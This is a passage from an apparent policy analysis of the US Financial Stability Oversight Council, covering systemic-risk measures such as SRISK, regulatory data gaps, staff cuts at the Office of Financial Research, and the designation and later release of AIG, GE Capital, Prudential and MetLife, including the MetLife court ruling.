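Even perfect data on every firm would leave the council with the problem of the ten funds, where the danger came from what they did together. The OFR publishes several tools that look across the system, including a Financial Stress Index and a Bank Systemic Risk Monitor. Academics have proposed many more. One of the best known is SRISK, which Brownlees and Engle (2017) presented in *SRISK*. It estimates how much capital a firm would lack in a severe market crash:

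SRISK = k·D − (1 − k)·W·(1 − LRMES)

- k is the share of its assets that a firm should fund with equity, here 8%.
- D is the firm's debt, taken from its accounts.
- W is the market value of its equity, meaning the share price times the number of shares.
- LRMES, the long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the fraction of W that shareholders would expect to lose in the crash. One common version defines the crash as a 40% fall in the stock market over six months.

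For example, a firm with debt of 900 and equity worth 100 has assets of 1,000. It needs equity equal to 8% of its assets, or 80, so it has enough. If a crash causes the expected 50% loss of equity, the firm has 50 in equity and 950 in assets. It then needs 76, so it is short by 26. The formula gives the same answer, since 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 50 = 72 − 46 = 26.

The rest of the system comes in through LRMES. This firm has a leverage of 10, like each of the ten funds, which lost about a fifth of their equity if one sold alone and about half if all ten sold together. With an expected loss of 22% instead of 50%, the shortfall drops from 26 to about 0.2. So nearly all of it comes from what everyone else does. (The comparison is loose, because SRISK holds debt fixed, whereas the ten funds repaid debt by selling assets.)

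To get a total for the system, analysts add up firms' capital shortfalls and leave out firms with a surplus, because a healthy firm is unlikely to give its spare capital to a failing rival during a crisis.

SRISK needs a share price, which rules out most hedge funds and private credit funds, and all credit unions. It also tends to give the least warning in a boom. If the firm's share price doubles while its debt and LRMES stay the same, W becomes 200, and the shortfall of 26 turns into a surplus of 20. Investors have become more optimistic, but the firm's borrowing is no safer. Analysts estimate LRMES from how the shares have moved with the market in the past, so it won't reflect a connection between firms that has not yet caused losses.

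Brownlees and Engle used past data to rank American financial firms by SRISK, and found that Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were among the top contributors to systemic risk as early as the first quarter of 2005. But they designed the measure after the crisis, when they already knew which firms had got into trouble. Brownlees, Chabot, Ghysels and colleagues (2020) ran a harder test in *Back to the Future*, applying SRISK and a rival measure to New York banks in eight panics before federal deposit insurance existed. The two measures helped to identify the dangerous banks up to six months ahead better than standard risk measures could alone. The evidence that they could predict trouble in the system as a whole was weaker.

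Brownlees worked on both studies, so the second isn't fully independent of the first. Together, they suggest that SRISK is more useful for choosing which firms to examine than for predicting when a crisis will come. If the council relied on SRISK, it would also miss the markets where firms have no traded shares, which are the markets it has had the poorest information about.

### Hedge funds

Hedge funds told regulators very little about their borrowing before the Dodd-Frank Act. The Act led to Form PF, which collects this information, and the Office of Financial Research now publishes totals from it in its Hedge Fund Monitor. In the second quarter of 2025, hedge funds held $11.8 trillion of assets on $4.5 trillion of investors' money. Their average leverage was 2.6, but the ten largest funds averaged 18.

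A fund that kept its leverage at 18 would have to sell $17 of assets for every $1 it lost. Real hedge funds often hold positions that offset each other, so a fall in prices usually costs them less than it cost the ten funds. But the offsetting can fail. In the Treasury basis trade, a fund uses mostly borrowed money to buy government bonds, sells futures contracts on similar bonds, and earns the small difference between the two prices. If the gap widens suddenly, the fund faces margin calls and may have to sell, as happened in March 2020. The council still finds the full size of this trade "difficult to quantify".

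The SEC and the CFTC have tried to collect more detail. In 2023 the SEC required advisers to large hedge funds to report certain emergencies, such as extreme losses, within 72 hours. In February 2024 the two agencies adopted a longer version of Form PF, which advisers were due to start using in March 2025. The agencies postponed it three times during 2025, the third time to October 1, 2026, so the 2025 figures above come from the older, less detailed form. The SEC also delayed its August 2024 requirement for more timely reporting by mutual funds and is considering whether to revise it.

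### Uncleared repo

Hedge funds do much of their borrowing through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, one firm sells a security to another and promises to buy it back at a set price, often the next day. This is in effect a loan with the security as collateral. Regulators could already see repos that passed through a clearing house or the Bank of New York Mellon's settlement system, but they did not regularly see those that two firms settled directly with each other.

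To fix this, the OFR used its power to require reports. It published a rule in 2024 and began collecting data on individual transactions that December. The part of the market regulators had not been able to see turned out to be its largest single segment, with about $5 trillion outstanding on an average day. The rest came to about $7 trillion, so regulators had been missing roughly two-fifths of the total.

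The data also showed that many lenders ask for little protection. A repo lender normally lends slightly less than the collateral is worth, and the difference is the haircut. With a haircut of 2%, a fund needs $2 of its own money to hold $100 of bonds, so its leverage could reach 50. With no haircut, the lender imposes no such limit. In nearly 66% of the uncleared repos, the haircut was zero or negative. This may be partly harmless, because almost a third of the amount outstanding is between companies in the same group, and some lenders take collateral against a client's whole portfolio. The council still thinks that low haircuts could increase losses in a shock.

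In early April 2025, when trade news made the Treasury market volatile, the OFR used the new data to look for signs that highly leveraged funds were dumping their positions. It sent its findings to other regulators every day, which according to the council's 2025 report "would have not been possible previously". Regulators got this feedback roughly as fast as the market moved. It is probably the best example of the council's observation powers working as Congress intended, though it came fourteen years after the Act.

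### Private credit

Progress has been slower in private credit, a term for which American regulators have no shared definition. The council put the assets of North American private credit funds at $1.1 trillion at the end of 2024, about twice the level five years earlier. This figure came from Preqin, a commercial data company, and includes about $305 billion that investors had promised but the funds had not yet lent.

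These loans are also hard to monitor because many of them let a borrower that can't pay its interest add it to the debt instead, an arrangement called payment-in-kind. The loan then doesn't count as late, though the borrower is in trouble and owes more every month. An analyst who watches late payments, the usual warning sign, could miss the problem.

In December 2024, regulators added questions about lending to nonbank financial firms to the Call Reports that banks file, and banks were answering them in full by June 2025. These loans totaled about $1.2 trillion. Separate data put banks' commitments to private credit funds at about $445 billion, though the council says the exact amount is unknown. These data cover one way losses could reach the banks, but they include little about the loans the funds themselves have made.

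The council also has limited data on collective investment funds, which banks run for retirement plans and similar clients and which hold at least $5.7 trillion. It reports data gaps for some funds that compete with money market funds and could face runs.

### The Office of Financial Research

The OFR's job is to close gaps like these, but the office has been shrinking. The first round of cuts came in President Trump's first term. According to PYMNTS's *Trump Administration Shrinks Finance Watchdog*, the office once had 217 employees and planned to cut its staff from 208 in fiscal 2016 to about 139. MPA reported that the administration wanted to cut the office's budget by 25%, to around $76 million. Staffing recovered under President Biden, and the original plan for fiscal 2025 was 231 full-time-equivalent employees.

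| Fiscal year | Spending, $ million | Full-time equivalent staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 119.1 | 162 |
| 2025 | 100.5 | 189 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 85.5 | 72 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 62.0 | 72 |

The 2025 staff figure probably overstates how many people were still working at the Office of Financial Research, which reports that it lost 47% of its workforce that year. Many of those who left took several months of paid leave first and probably still counted as staff. The fall in spending between 2026 and 2027 is also less significant than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from the end of severance and other one-off layoff costs.

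Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) reports that the office had 196 employees at the start of Trump's second term and about 100 in March 2026, when managers announced the latest layoffs, which would leave 70. Republicans in Congress tried to abolish the office in 2025 through a budget bill, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision couldn't be included. The cuts don't reduce the federal deficit, since fees on large financial firms pay for the office.

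The 2026 plan cuts the data centre from 20 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal 2024 to 10, and the research centre from 37 to 24. A current and a former employee told Government Executive that the data team was already down to a few people. The repo rule still applies, but fewer people are left to check and interpret the data and notice new gaps.

Republicans who wanted to abolish the OFR argued that it duplicates other agencies' work and that the council can do its own research. More than fifty former officials and academics, including former chairs of the Fed, replied in June 2025 that cutting the office would be a mistake because it fills gaps in research. The repo collection supports their view, since no other agency had the data. But the office had many more staff during the years when it also lacked the data, so a large staff isn't enough. The council's own office is small and poorly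 placed to take over the OFR's work.

The OFR presents the change as an efficiency measure. GARP (2026) quotes it as saying that it has "sharpened our focus on core mission activities" and used artificial intelligence to work more efficiently. It met its performance targets in 2025, updating 99% of its monitors and answering all of the council's research requests on time. However, these targets don't measure whether the office notices dangers that nobody has asked about.

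### Fewer vulnerabilities

The annual report is the closest thing the council has to a published process model. Under Yellen, it was organised around vulnerabilities, weaknesses that could turn a shock into a crisis. The 2023 report identified 14 potential risks, including AI for the first time (American Banker, *FSOC raises alarm on financial stability risks from AI*). The 2024 report was 140 pages long. In the 2025 report, the word "vulnerabilities" no longer appeared in the table of contents (cryptonewz, 2025).

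| Subject | Under Yellen | In the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| AI | An emerging risk (2023) | A priority, mainly as an opportunity |
| Private credit | A source of vulnerabilities (2023) | To be monitored, under corporate credit |
| Nonbank mortgage servicing | A source of vulnerabilities (2023) | No heading of its own |
| Digital assets | A concern (2024) | To be monitored |
| Climate change | A risk (2023) | No heading |

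The 2025 report's four priorities are the Treasury market, cyberattacks, bank regulation and AI. The council also lists ten markets and types of institution to monitor, from commercial real estate to insurers, making fourteen subjects in all, the same number as the risks of 2023. The table of contents suggests a milder narrowing of the council's analysis than the sharp one Balavadze (2026) describes in *How FSOC Reframed Financial Stability in 2025*. But only the four priorities come with specific recommendations, and the one on bank regulation is largely about easing rules.

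Bessent justified the change by complaining to the Senate that earlier councils had seen vulnerabilities nearly everywhere. *Treasury Secretary Links Financial Stability to Growth* quotes him as saying that the new structure was "tuning out the white noise". He also complained of "regulation by reflex". If listing a market tends to lead to new rules, listing a harmless one can lead to unnecessary rules. His concern about attention is also reasonable, because an unranked list of fourteen dangers gives an agency head little idea of where to start.

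Critics reply that a controller will lose sight of a hazard it stops recording. An OFR employee told Government Executive that the administration doesn't "want those risks being pointed out". Atkins (2025), in *Remarks before the US Financial Stability Oversight Council*, had already denied that the focus on growth would diminish the council's monitoring.

Atkins is largely right so far about private credit. The council gave it several pages in the 2025 report and discussed it again in March 2026. The Fed also monitors it separately. Half of the market contacts the Fed surveyed for its May 2026 stability report named private credit as a potential threat, and half named AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed report* (2026).

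The report no longer makes a recommendation on private credit. All nine voting members serving in December 2025 signed the same statement, which says that the issues and recommendations in the report "should be fully addressed". For private credit, that means only more monitoring, so a member can sign in good faith without asking whether any agency should act.

The critics have a stronger case on climate change, because the council stopped listing it as a risk and also closed the committees that monitored it. A month after the committees closed, the banking regulators withdrew their principles on how large banks should manage climate risk. Bessent may be right that climate change poses little danger to the financial system, but the council now has fewer ways to find out if he is wrong. It could have kept climate change on a longer list of risks and ranked it near the bottom, which would have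 been an easy way to keep minor risks from distracting from major ones.

The 2026 report will be the second under the new approach. Treasury staff were still planning it in July, and Newsroom America's list of votes for the September meeting doesn't include one on the report.

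## How a company is designated, and the four that were

Designation is the strongest action the council can take by its own vote. It puts a nonbank financial company under the Fed's supervision and exposes it to stricter rules than its competitors face, even if the company has broken no law and is financially sound. The council has designated four companies: the insurers American International Group (AIG), Prudential Financial and MetLife, and GE Capital, the finance arm of the industrial group General Electric (GE). None of them is still designated.

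### The legal test

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets the council designate a company on either of two grounds. The distress standard is met if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the country's financial stability. The activities standard is met if the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could pose such a threat, whether or not the company is in distress.

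FSOC's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2012) combines rules of procedure with guidance on how the council would judge companies. It defines a threat to financial stability as damage to financial markets, or to the business of moving money from savers to borrowers, that is severe enough to hurt the wider economy significantly. It defines a company as being in material financial distress when the company is in imminent danger of insolvency or default. The council said it would assume this distress would occur when the economy was weak and the rest of the industry was already under stress.

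The council based all four designations on the distress standard. In applying it, the council considered how much harm would follow if the company got into serious trouble, without considering how likely that trouble was. MetLife later challenged this reading in court.

Congress also listed ten factors that the council has to consider:

- the company's leverage;
- its exposures that don't appear on its balance sheet;
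- its dealings with other large financial companies;
- its importance as a lender to households, businesses and state and local governments, and as a source of ready money for the financial system;
- its importance as a lender to low-income, minority or underserved communities;
- how far it manages assets for others instead of owning them;
- the nature, size and mix of its activities;
- how closely other agencies already regulate it;
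- the amount and nature of its financial assets;
- the amount and types of its liabilities, including its reliance on short-term funding.

The council can add any other factor related to risk. The 2012 guidance sorts the factors into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how easily other firms could take over the company's services) indicate how much damage a failure would do. Leverage, reliance on short-term funding and existing regulation indicate how easily the company could fail. There is no formula for combining them and no minimum score, so designation is a matter of judgement, and at least two-thirds of the members have to agree.

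### Three stages

The 2012 process began with a numerical screen. A company went on to the second stage if it had at least $50 billion of assets and met at least one of five other tests.

| Stage 1 test | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Total assets (required) | $50 billion |
| Credit default swaps on the company | $30 billion |
| Derivative liabilities | $3.5 billion |
| Total debt | $20 billion |
| Leverage | 15 to 1 |
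| Debt due within a year, as a share of assets | 10% |

A credit default swap pays out if a company defaults, so a large volume of swaps on one company suggests that many firms would be affected by its failure. The derivative and debt tests also roughly measure how much other firms have at stake. The council estimated that fewer than 50 companies would meet the thresholds, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *FSOC Poised to Begin Nonbank SIFI Designations Following Release of Final Rule*.

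The council found that its tests for debt, leverage and short-term debt would each have caught both Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in the crisis. This is weaker evidence for the tests than it seems, because the council had chosen the thresholds by studying historical data on large financial firms. But the tests only had to identify companies worth a closer look, and the council could also examine any company they missed.

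The screen is much less suited to the danger in the ten-fund example. Suppose each fund has $40 billion of assets. Each is too small to meet the size test, so none advances beyond stage 1, although together they hold $400 billion and will all sell at once. If each has $100 billion of assets instead, its $90 billion of debt takes it to stage 2, where the council would examine it as a single company. But in the example, a single fund selling alone did little harm. The guidance lets the council consider together the funds that one adviser manages, particularly if they hold similar assets, but it has no comparable provision for ten similar funds with ten different managers.

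In stage 2, the council studied each remaining company, mostly using public information and what regulators already knew. In stage 3, it notified the company, gathered confidential information from it through the OFR, and gave it at least 30 days to argue its case in writing. If two-thirds of the members then voted for a proposed designation, the company had 30 days to request a hearing. After the hearing, the council had 60 days to decide. A final designation needed another two-thirds vote, and the company could challenge it in court.

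Prudential's designation became final eleven months after the council voted, on October 18, 2012, to move a group of companies to stage 3. The council proposed the designation on June 3, 2013, and made its final decision on September 19. A run like the one on Bear Stearns would be over long before that. In an emergency, the council can skip the notice and hearing with another two-thirds vote, but designation is basically a way to prepare well before a crisis.

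### How trouble at GE Capital could have spread

The guidance names three channels through which a company's distress could reach the rest of the system. FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016) illustrates them most clearly in its account of GE Capital. It summarises the reasons for the company's 2013 designation, then explains why they no longer applied.

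**Exposure.** A company's failure imposes losses on those who lent to it or traded with it. GE Capital borrowed heavily by issuing commercial paper, short-term IOUs that it constantly had to replace with new ones. It was the largest issuer in the American market, with $43 billion outstanding, though this was only 3.3% of the total.

A default by GE Capital could do harm beyond the direct losses on 3.3% of the market, because many of the holders were money market funds, which aimed to keep their shares worth exactly $1. Suppose such a fund has 2% of its money in GE Capital's paper and gets half of it back after a default. The fund loses 1%, and its shares are worth 99 cents. Investors who leave before the fund adjusts its price still get a full dollar, so everyone has a reason to leave first. Funds facing withdrawals stop buying commercial paper from anyone, which can hurt large banks that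 borrow in the same market, even those that have never dealt with GE Capital.

**Asset liquidation.** A company that needs cash quickly may have to sell assets and lower their price for other owners, as the ten funds did. GE Capital's portfolio was comparable to those of the largest financial institutions, so its sales alone could have an effect like that of all ten funds selling together. Its dependence on short-term borrowing made a forced sale more likely, because it would have to sell assets or cut its lending if investors stopped renewing its commercial paper.

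**Critical function or service.** Customers may depend on something no other company can quickly provide. GE Capital financed more than 243,000 commercial customers, 201,000 small businesses and 57 million consumers in the United States, and was one of the largest lenders to mid-sized companies and the aviation industry. The council thought losing this credit could make a crisis worse, but it based its case mainly on the other two channels.

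The money market part of the argument is the most convincing, because something very similar had happened with Lehman's short-term debt in 2008. But that part depended on the rules for money market funds, which the SEC changed in 2014. When the council released GE Capital, some of the funds most prone to runs were about to lose their fixed $1 price, so the danger from GE Capital's commercial paper would probably have fallen somewhat even if the company had changed nothing.

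### Four companies, four votes

| Company | Designated | Vote | Opposed | How it got out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 8, 2013 | Unanimous | Nobody | The council released it in September 2017 |
| GE Capital | July 8, 2013 | 9–0, SEC chair recused | Nobody | The council released it on June 28, 2016 |
| Prudential | September 19, 2013 | 7–2, SEC chair recused | Acting FHFA director; insurance member | The council released it on October 16, 2018 |
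| MetLife | December 18, 2014 | 9–1 | Insurance member | It won in court in March 2016, and the government dropped its appeal in January 2018 |

The first two cases caused little open conflict. FSOC's *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding American International Group, Inc* (2013), published together with the resolution on GE Capital, records that neither company asked for a hearing. AIG would have struggled to argue that its failure could not harm others, since the government had rescued it with $85 billion in September 2008.

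Prudential requested a hearing and lost, but it came close to avoiding designation. All ten voting seats on the council were filled at the time, and seven members voted to designate. If the SEC chair still counted as serving after she recused herself, seven was the minimum required.

MetLife objected too. The council notified it of a proposed designation on September 4, 2014, and held an oral hearing before the final vote, according to a Treasury Department announcement that doesn't name MetLife but fits only its case. Roy Woodall, the council's insurance member, voted against both Prudential's designation and MetLife's.

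### The dispute over Prudential

FSOC's *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding Prudential Financial, Inc* (2013) includes objections from Woodall, from Edward DeMarco, the acting director of the FHFA, and from John Huff, the council's nonvoting state insurance regulator. They mainly disputed the council's account of a run on a life insurer.

Many life insurance policies build up savings, and a policyholder can usually cancel the policy and collect the cash. The council worried that if Prudential were in distress, large numbers of policyholders would cancel at once. Prudential would then have to sell corporate bonds and other assets quickly, and frightened customers of other insurers might cancel their policies too.

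The dissenters replied that insurance customers don't behave like bank depositors. Someone who cancels a policy may owe a penalty and tax, and loses coverage that may be hard to replace if their health has declined. Prudential's contracts let it delay many of the payments, and state regulators could halt withdrawals. Woodall said that no run of the assumed speed and scale had ever happened, and that the scenario required all of Prudential's insurance subsidiaries to fail together. DeMarco pointed out that withdrawals across the insurance industry had stayed contained even at the height of the crisis.

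The council answered that delaying payments could alarm customers of other insurers. Huff called this speculation, and Woodall thought a halt might just as easily reassure people. None of them had data to settle the matter, because no insurer of Prudential's size had ever failed. Woodall took the absence of such failures as evidence that state regulation worked. But the industry's biggest test in living memory, in 2008, included the rescue of AIG, so that year's low withdrawals are weak evidence of what policyholders would do without a rescue.

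The dissenters had a stronger argument about exposure. Carrier Management (2013) quotes DeMarco as saying that no large financial institution had more than a trivial amount of its capital exposed to Prudential. The council largely accepted this, but argued that the exposures were significant when added together. Woodall objected that, by this reasoning, any sufficiently large company would be a threat, although the council had said size alone was not the test.

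Small losses at many firms can be dangerous if each firm reacts in a way that hurts the others, as the ten funds did, but the total matters much less if the firms absorb their losses and carry on. Woodall complained that the council had not shown which of these would happen. He found no model or data connecting Prudential's distress to serious damage in the wider economy.

He also thought that the council should have examined Prudential under the activities standard. A designation based only on distress didn't tell the company or its regulators which activities to change. This is a practical problem for a control action meant to make a company safer, and it became more important when the four companies started looking for ways to end their designations.

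The dissenters clearly had the insurance expertise, but they also had a point of view. Huff was himself a state insurance regulator, and the designation implied that the states couldn't handle Prudential alone. Woodall raised a different concern, about outside influence. On July 18, 2013, before Prudential's hearing, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, had included the company on its first list of globally important insurers. Woodall worried that the listing would make it awkward for the council not to designate Prudential.

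### What designation changed

Section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for designated companies, covering capital, leverage, liquidity (the ability to pay debts as they fall due) and risk management. Setting them for GE Capital took two years. GE was already selling much of the business when the Federal Reserve (2015) issued its final order on July 20, 2015, so the Fed divided the standards into two phases.

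Phase one consisted of basic capital and liquidity requirements. Phase two, as set out in the order that the Federal Register (2015) printed, would have added:

- a risk committee and stricter risk management;
- additional capital and leverage requirements;
- capital planning and stress tests, which estimate a company's losses in a severe downturn;
- further liquidity requirements;
- limits on transactions within the GE group.

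The council released GE Capital eleven months after the order, before phase two began, so the most demanding part of the Fed's standards never applied to it. GE Capital was the only designated company for which the Fed had finished writing standards.

The Fed had still not completed any capital rules for designated insurers when Prudential left in 2018, five years after its designation. Bank capital rules are designed for companies that mostly make loans and take deposits, whereas a life insurer may invest for thirty years to meet a promise it has already made. Woodall warned in 2013 that section 171 of the Act, known as the Collins Amendment, might force the Fed to apply bank-style minimums to insurers anyway. Congress gave the Fed more freedom in December 2014, and the Fed published an outline of capital rules for designated insurers in 2016.

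Designation still had effects. The Fed's staff supervised each insurer as a whole group, which no state regulator did, and designated companies, commonly called systemically important financial institutions (SIFIs), had to prepare plans for how they could fail in an orderly way. In *The Last SIFI*, the law professor Jeremy Kress reports Prudential's estimate that designation added $135 million a year to its compliance costs. Prudential had an obvious interest in a high estimate, and the amount is less than 0.02% of its $832 billion of assets.

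In control terms, the delay between the decision to designate a company and its full effect was longer than most of the designations lasted. A designated insurer spent years under supervision without knowing how much capital it would need. This uncertainty burdened the companies, but it may also have given them a reason to shed the designation before the rules took effect.

### GE Capital sells its way out

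GE Capital started meeting with the staff of the council's members in early 2015 to discuss how it could reduce the risks they had identified. In April 2015 it announced a plan that, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, had "an explicit goal of seeking de-designation". It had about $482 billion of assets in March 2015 and did most of its shrinking over the following year.

By the time of its release, GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half since its designation. It had moved away from short-term borrowing and had fewer connections with large financial institutions. It no longer lent to American consumers or small businesses, and it had given up its American banks. Goldman Sachs's bank took over the last of its deposits in April 2016. GE Capital applied for release on March 31, 2016, and the Council granted it three months later by a unanimous vote, with one member recused.

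Lofchie's *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital* quotes Jacob Lew, the Treasury Secretary, as saying that the decision showed designation to be "a two-way process". On this view, designation works partly as an incentive. The council identifies the features that make a company dangerous, stricter rules make those features expensive, and the company gets rid of them to escape the rules, so regulators don't have to decide which businesses it should sell.

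GE Capital's case fits this account well. The company made the changes that the council's reasons would suggest, above all in its short-term funding, and announced its plan shortly before the Fed completed the standards. Two of the insurers also shrank. Kress reports that AIG was about 10% smaller at its release than at its designation, and that MetLife shrank by nearly 20% when it spun off its American retail business. According to American Banker's *Prudential, the last nonbank SIFI, sheds the label*, concern about designation was part of why MetLife restructured.

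But GE also had other reasons to shrink GE Capital. The Fed described GE's plan as keeping only the finance businesses that supported its industrial ones, a strategy a manufacturer might choose without pressure from regulators. With only four companies and no comparison group, the evidence supports the claim that designation encouraged shrinking, but isn't enough to determine by how much.

A loan still exists after GE Capital sells it, so the sale makes the system safer only if the new owner has steadier funding or closer supervision. Moving deposits to a bank that the Fed already oversaw probably met that test. For assets sold elsewhere, the answer depends on the buyer, so it can't be found by reviewing GE Capital alone.

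### AIG and Prudential leave

AIG's release in September 2017 caused a milder dispute than the later one over Prudential. The council could cite AIG's reduced size, and Janet Yellen, then chair of the Fed, voted for the release. Melvin Watt, then the FHFA's director, dissented. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the decision "extremely unwise".

Kress reports that part of the council's evidence was that AIG's SRISK, a measure of its expected capital shortfall in a market crash, had fallen close to zero by 2013. The council designated AIG that same year, so this improvement could hardly explain why the company had become safe enough to release four years later.

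Prudential had not shrunk. It decided in 2013 not to sue over its designation, as American Banker's *Prudential Drops Attempt to Overturn Systemic Designation* reported, but contested the designation in August 2016, during the council's annual review. On November 17, nine days after Donald Trump won the presidential election, it asked the council to delay its decision until an appeals court had ruled on MetLife. A year later, with the appeal still unresolved, it asked the council to resume. Kress thinks Prudential was waiting for a council more sympathetic to deregulation. The dates fit his theory, though MetLife's case was also a good reason to wait.

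Kress calculates from the council's figures that Prudential's assets had grown by 17% since 2013, its repurchase agreements by 45%, and its derivatives by 37%. He argues that the council changed its mind about the original decision, which its procedures didn't allow. Under those procedures, an annual review would focus on material changes in the company or its markets since the previous review.

FSOC's explanation of its decision on Prudential (*Notice and Explanation of the Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's*, 2018) reports that the company's leverage had fallen and that it held more assets it could sell easily. In a model of fire sales, Prudential ranked 11th among large financial institutions for one kind of shock and 16th for another. Kress therefore exaggerates when he says that the council didn't even try to show that risk had fallen. But the council conceded that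 parts of the business had not changed materially, and its central conclusion relied on a new estimate of how many customers would withdraw their money.

It used three sources for that estimate, and Kress finds fault with all of them:

- AIG's customers in 2008 withdrew relatively little, but the government was rescuing the company at the time.
- Several life insurers failed in the early 1990s, but they were small and markets were calm.
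- A credit rating agency, A.M. Best, had a model of Prudential's cash needs, but its analysts didn't cite specific data to support the assumptions.

The council admitted most of these weaknesses. They show that the new estimate was uncertain, but the 2013 estimate was not based on any precedent. Woodall and Huff had already given good reasons to think the original scenario was too extreme. A controller should be able to correct its process model even if the process has not changed. A rule that let it review only changes in the company would prevent it from correcting any mistake it made at the start.

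The council's use of evidence is harder to defend. It cited SRISK in favour of releasing AIG, an insurer. A year later, when Prudential, another insurer, had the third-highest SRISK of any American financial company, behind Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, the council dismissed the measure as unsuited to the long-term business of insurance. That objection may well be sound, but it applies to AIG too.

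Outsiders also can't check the most important comparison, because the published explanation leaves out the amounts policyholders could have withdrawn immediately in 2012 and 2017. Money and Banking's *Taking the Sock Out of FSOC* (2018) counted nearly 700 redactions in the document. The council has a legal duty to protect confidential information, but without these amounts, readers have to take its conclusion largely on trust.

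The council also did not say clearly that it had been wrong in 2013, as American Action Forum's *The Unravelling of FSOC* notes. Prudential announced that it had never qualified for designation, according to Banking and Finance Law Daily (2018). Watt voted for the release but complained, in FSOC's *Prudential Financial Inc Member Views*, that the council had still never assessed the company under the activities standard. Woodall had made the same complaint five years earlier.

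Releasing Prudential may have been the right decision and still have weakened designation as an incentive to change. GE Capital gave up more than half its business to have its designation removed, while Prudential grew and was released after a change of administration. Companies are more likely to make expensive changes if they expect to stay designated until they do.

The council last designated a nonbank company, MetLife, in December 2014. Since it released Prudential in October 2018, no nonbank company has been under Fed supervision by designation, apart from the clearing houses and similar utilities that it designates under a separate power.

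## The MetLife ruling and the changing designation rules

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives the council the power to designate a company, under a legal test that Congress has not changed since 2010. The council's ability to use that power, however, has changed a great deal. A judge overturned MetLife's designation in 2016, and the government dropped its appeal in 2018. Since then the council has replaced its designation guidance twice and proposed to replace it again.

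Guidance matters because a court can overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency departs from its published approach without explaining why. The council's guidance isn't law, and the council doesn't have to publish any. But when the council promises to take a step before a designation, a company can sue if the council skips that step or does it badly.

### How MetLife won

MetLife sued in January 2015. On March 30, 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington rescinded the designation. She ruled on whether the council had reasoned properly, not on whether MetLife's failure would endanger the financial system. She faulted how the council handled the likelihood of distress, the size of the harm and the cost of designation.

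On likelihood, Collyer relied on the council's 2012 guidance. Three of the guidance's six categories of factors concerned how easily a company could fail, and she read this as a commitment to assess how vulnerable MetLife was. The council had instead assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. She held that the council was free to change its approach but had to acknowledge the change. The council insisted that nothing had changed.

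The council restated its answer seven years later in its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023). The test in Section 113 is whether a company's distress "could pose a threat", which takes the distress as given. The council argued that the ten statutory factors can't contain an implicit test of how likely distress is, because they also apply to the activities standard, which doesn't depend on distress. This is a good reading of the Act, but Collyer's objection was about the council's earlier guidance. To address that, the council removed from the 2023 version any commitment to assess how likely distress is.

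The 2012 guidance set the threshold for harm at "significant damage" to the broader economy. Collyer found that the council had described how MetLife's failure could hurt others but had never estimated the losses, identified which institutions would struggle with them, or shown how the market would then become unstable. Woodall had made much the same complaint about Prudential. The council argued that the Act calls for a judgement about what could happen, not a forecast. In 2023 it added that the exact severity of a threat may not be apparent "until it is too late".

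The council had refused to consider how much designation would cost MetLife. MetLife argued that billions of dollars in new costs could make it more vulnerable to distress. Six months after the designation, in *Michigan v. EPA*, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency had to give cost some consideration before regulating certain emissions, because the Clean Air Act allowed it to regulate only where "appropriate and necessary". Collyer applied similar reasoning to section 113, which lets the council consider other "risk-related factors" that it "deems appropriate".

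The council had several replies:

- The cost of supervision isn't a risk-related factor, because it doesn't affect how much damage a company's distress would do.
- The clause about other factors permits the council to consider them but doesn't oblige it to.
- Congress explicitly required cost-benefit analysis in other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act and left it out of section 113.
- The Fed writes the rules for a designated company after the designation, so the council can't know the costs in advance.

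The contrast with other parts of the Act is probably the most persuasive of these arguments. The claim that cost is unrelated to risk is less convincing, since a large enough expense could weaken a company. The council says that nobody has described a credible case in which this would worsen the damage from a failure, but MetLife's point was about the chance of failure. The Supreme Court said in *Michigan* that it was not requiring a formal cost-benefit analysis, so even if Collyer was right about cost, the council might satisfy the law with something much less elaborate.

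### The appeal without a ruling

The government appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments in October 2016 but never ruled. After the change of administration, the council and MetLife settled in January 2018. By the council's account, it maintained in the settlement that the designation had been lawful, and MetLife gave up any right to argue in later proceedings against the council that the cost part of the ruling had settled the issue. The next month Collyer declined to vacate part of her opinion. She noted that it didn't bind other courts and "stands on its own persuasive value, to the extent it has any".

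The ruling therefore freed only MetLife and set no binding precedent. The council itself extended the ruling's reasoning to every other company in its December 2019 guidance, which committed it to assess the likelihood of distress and perform a cost-benefit analysis. It had told Collyer it didn't have to do either. The guidance also made designation a last resort.

A later council can reverse such commitments, but doing so takes time. In March 2019 the council adopted a rule promising to ask for public comment before amending its guidance. Yellen had been in office for more than two years when the council proposed new guidance to undo the earlier restrictions on April 21, 2023. The council adopted it on November 3, and it took effect on January 16, 2024, nearly nine months after the proposal.

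### Can a regulator estimate the damage?

Collyer's objections on harm and cost raise the question of whether any regulator can estimate the damage from a firm's collapse in advance. This is harder to answer than whether the council followed its guidance, because the damage depends on how other firms react.

The ten-fund example assumed that every 100 of sales lowers the price by 1%. Suppose a regulator knows everything else about the funds but is unsure of that number.

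| Price fall per 100 of sales | Total price fall, including the first 2% | Equity left in each fund, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.3% | 6.9 |
| 1% | 6.4% | 4.9 |
| 1.5% | 11.5% | 2.5 |

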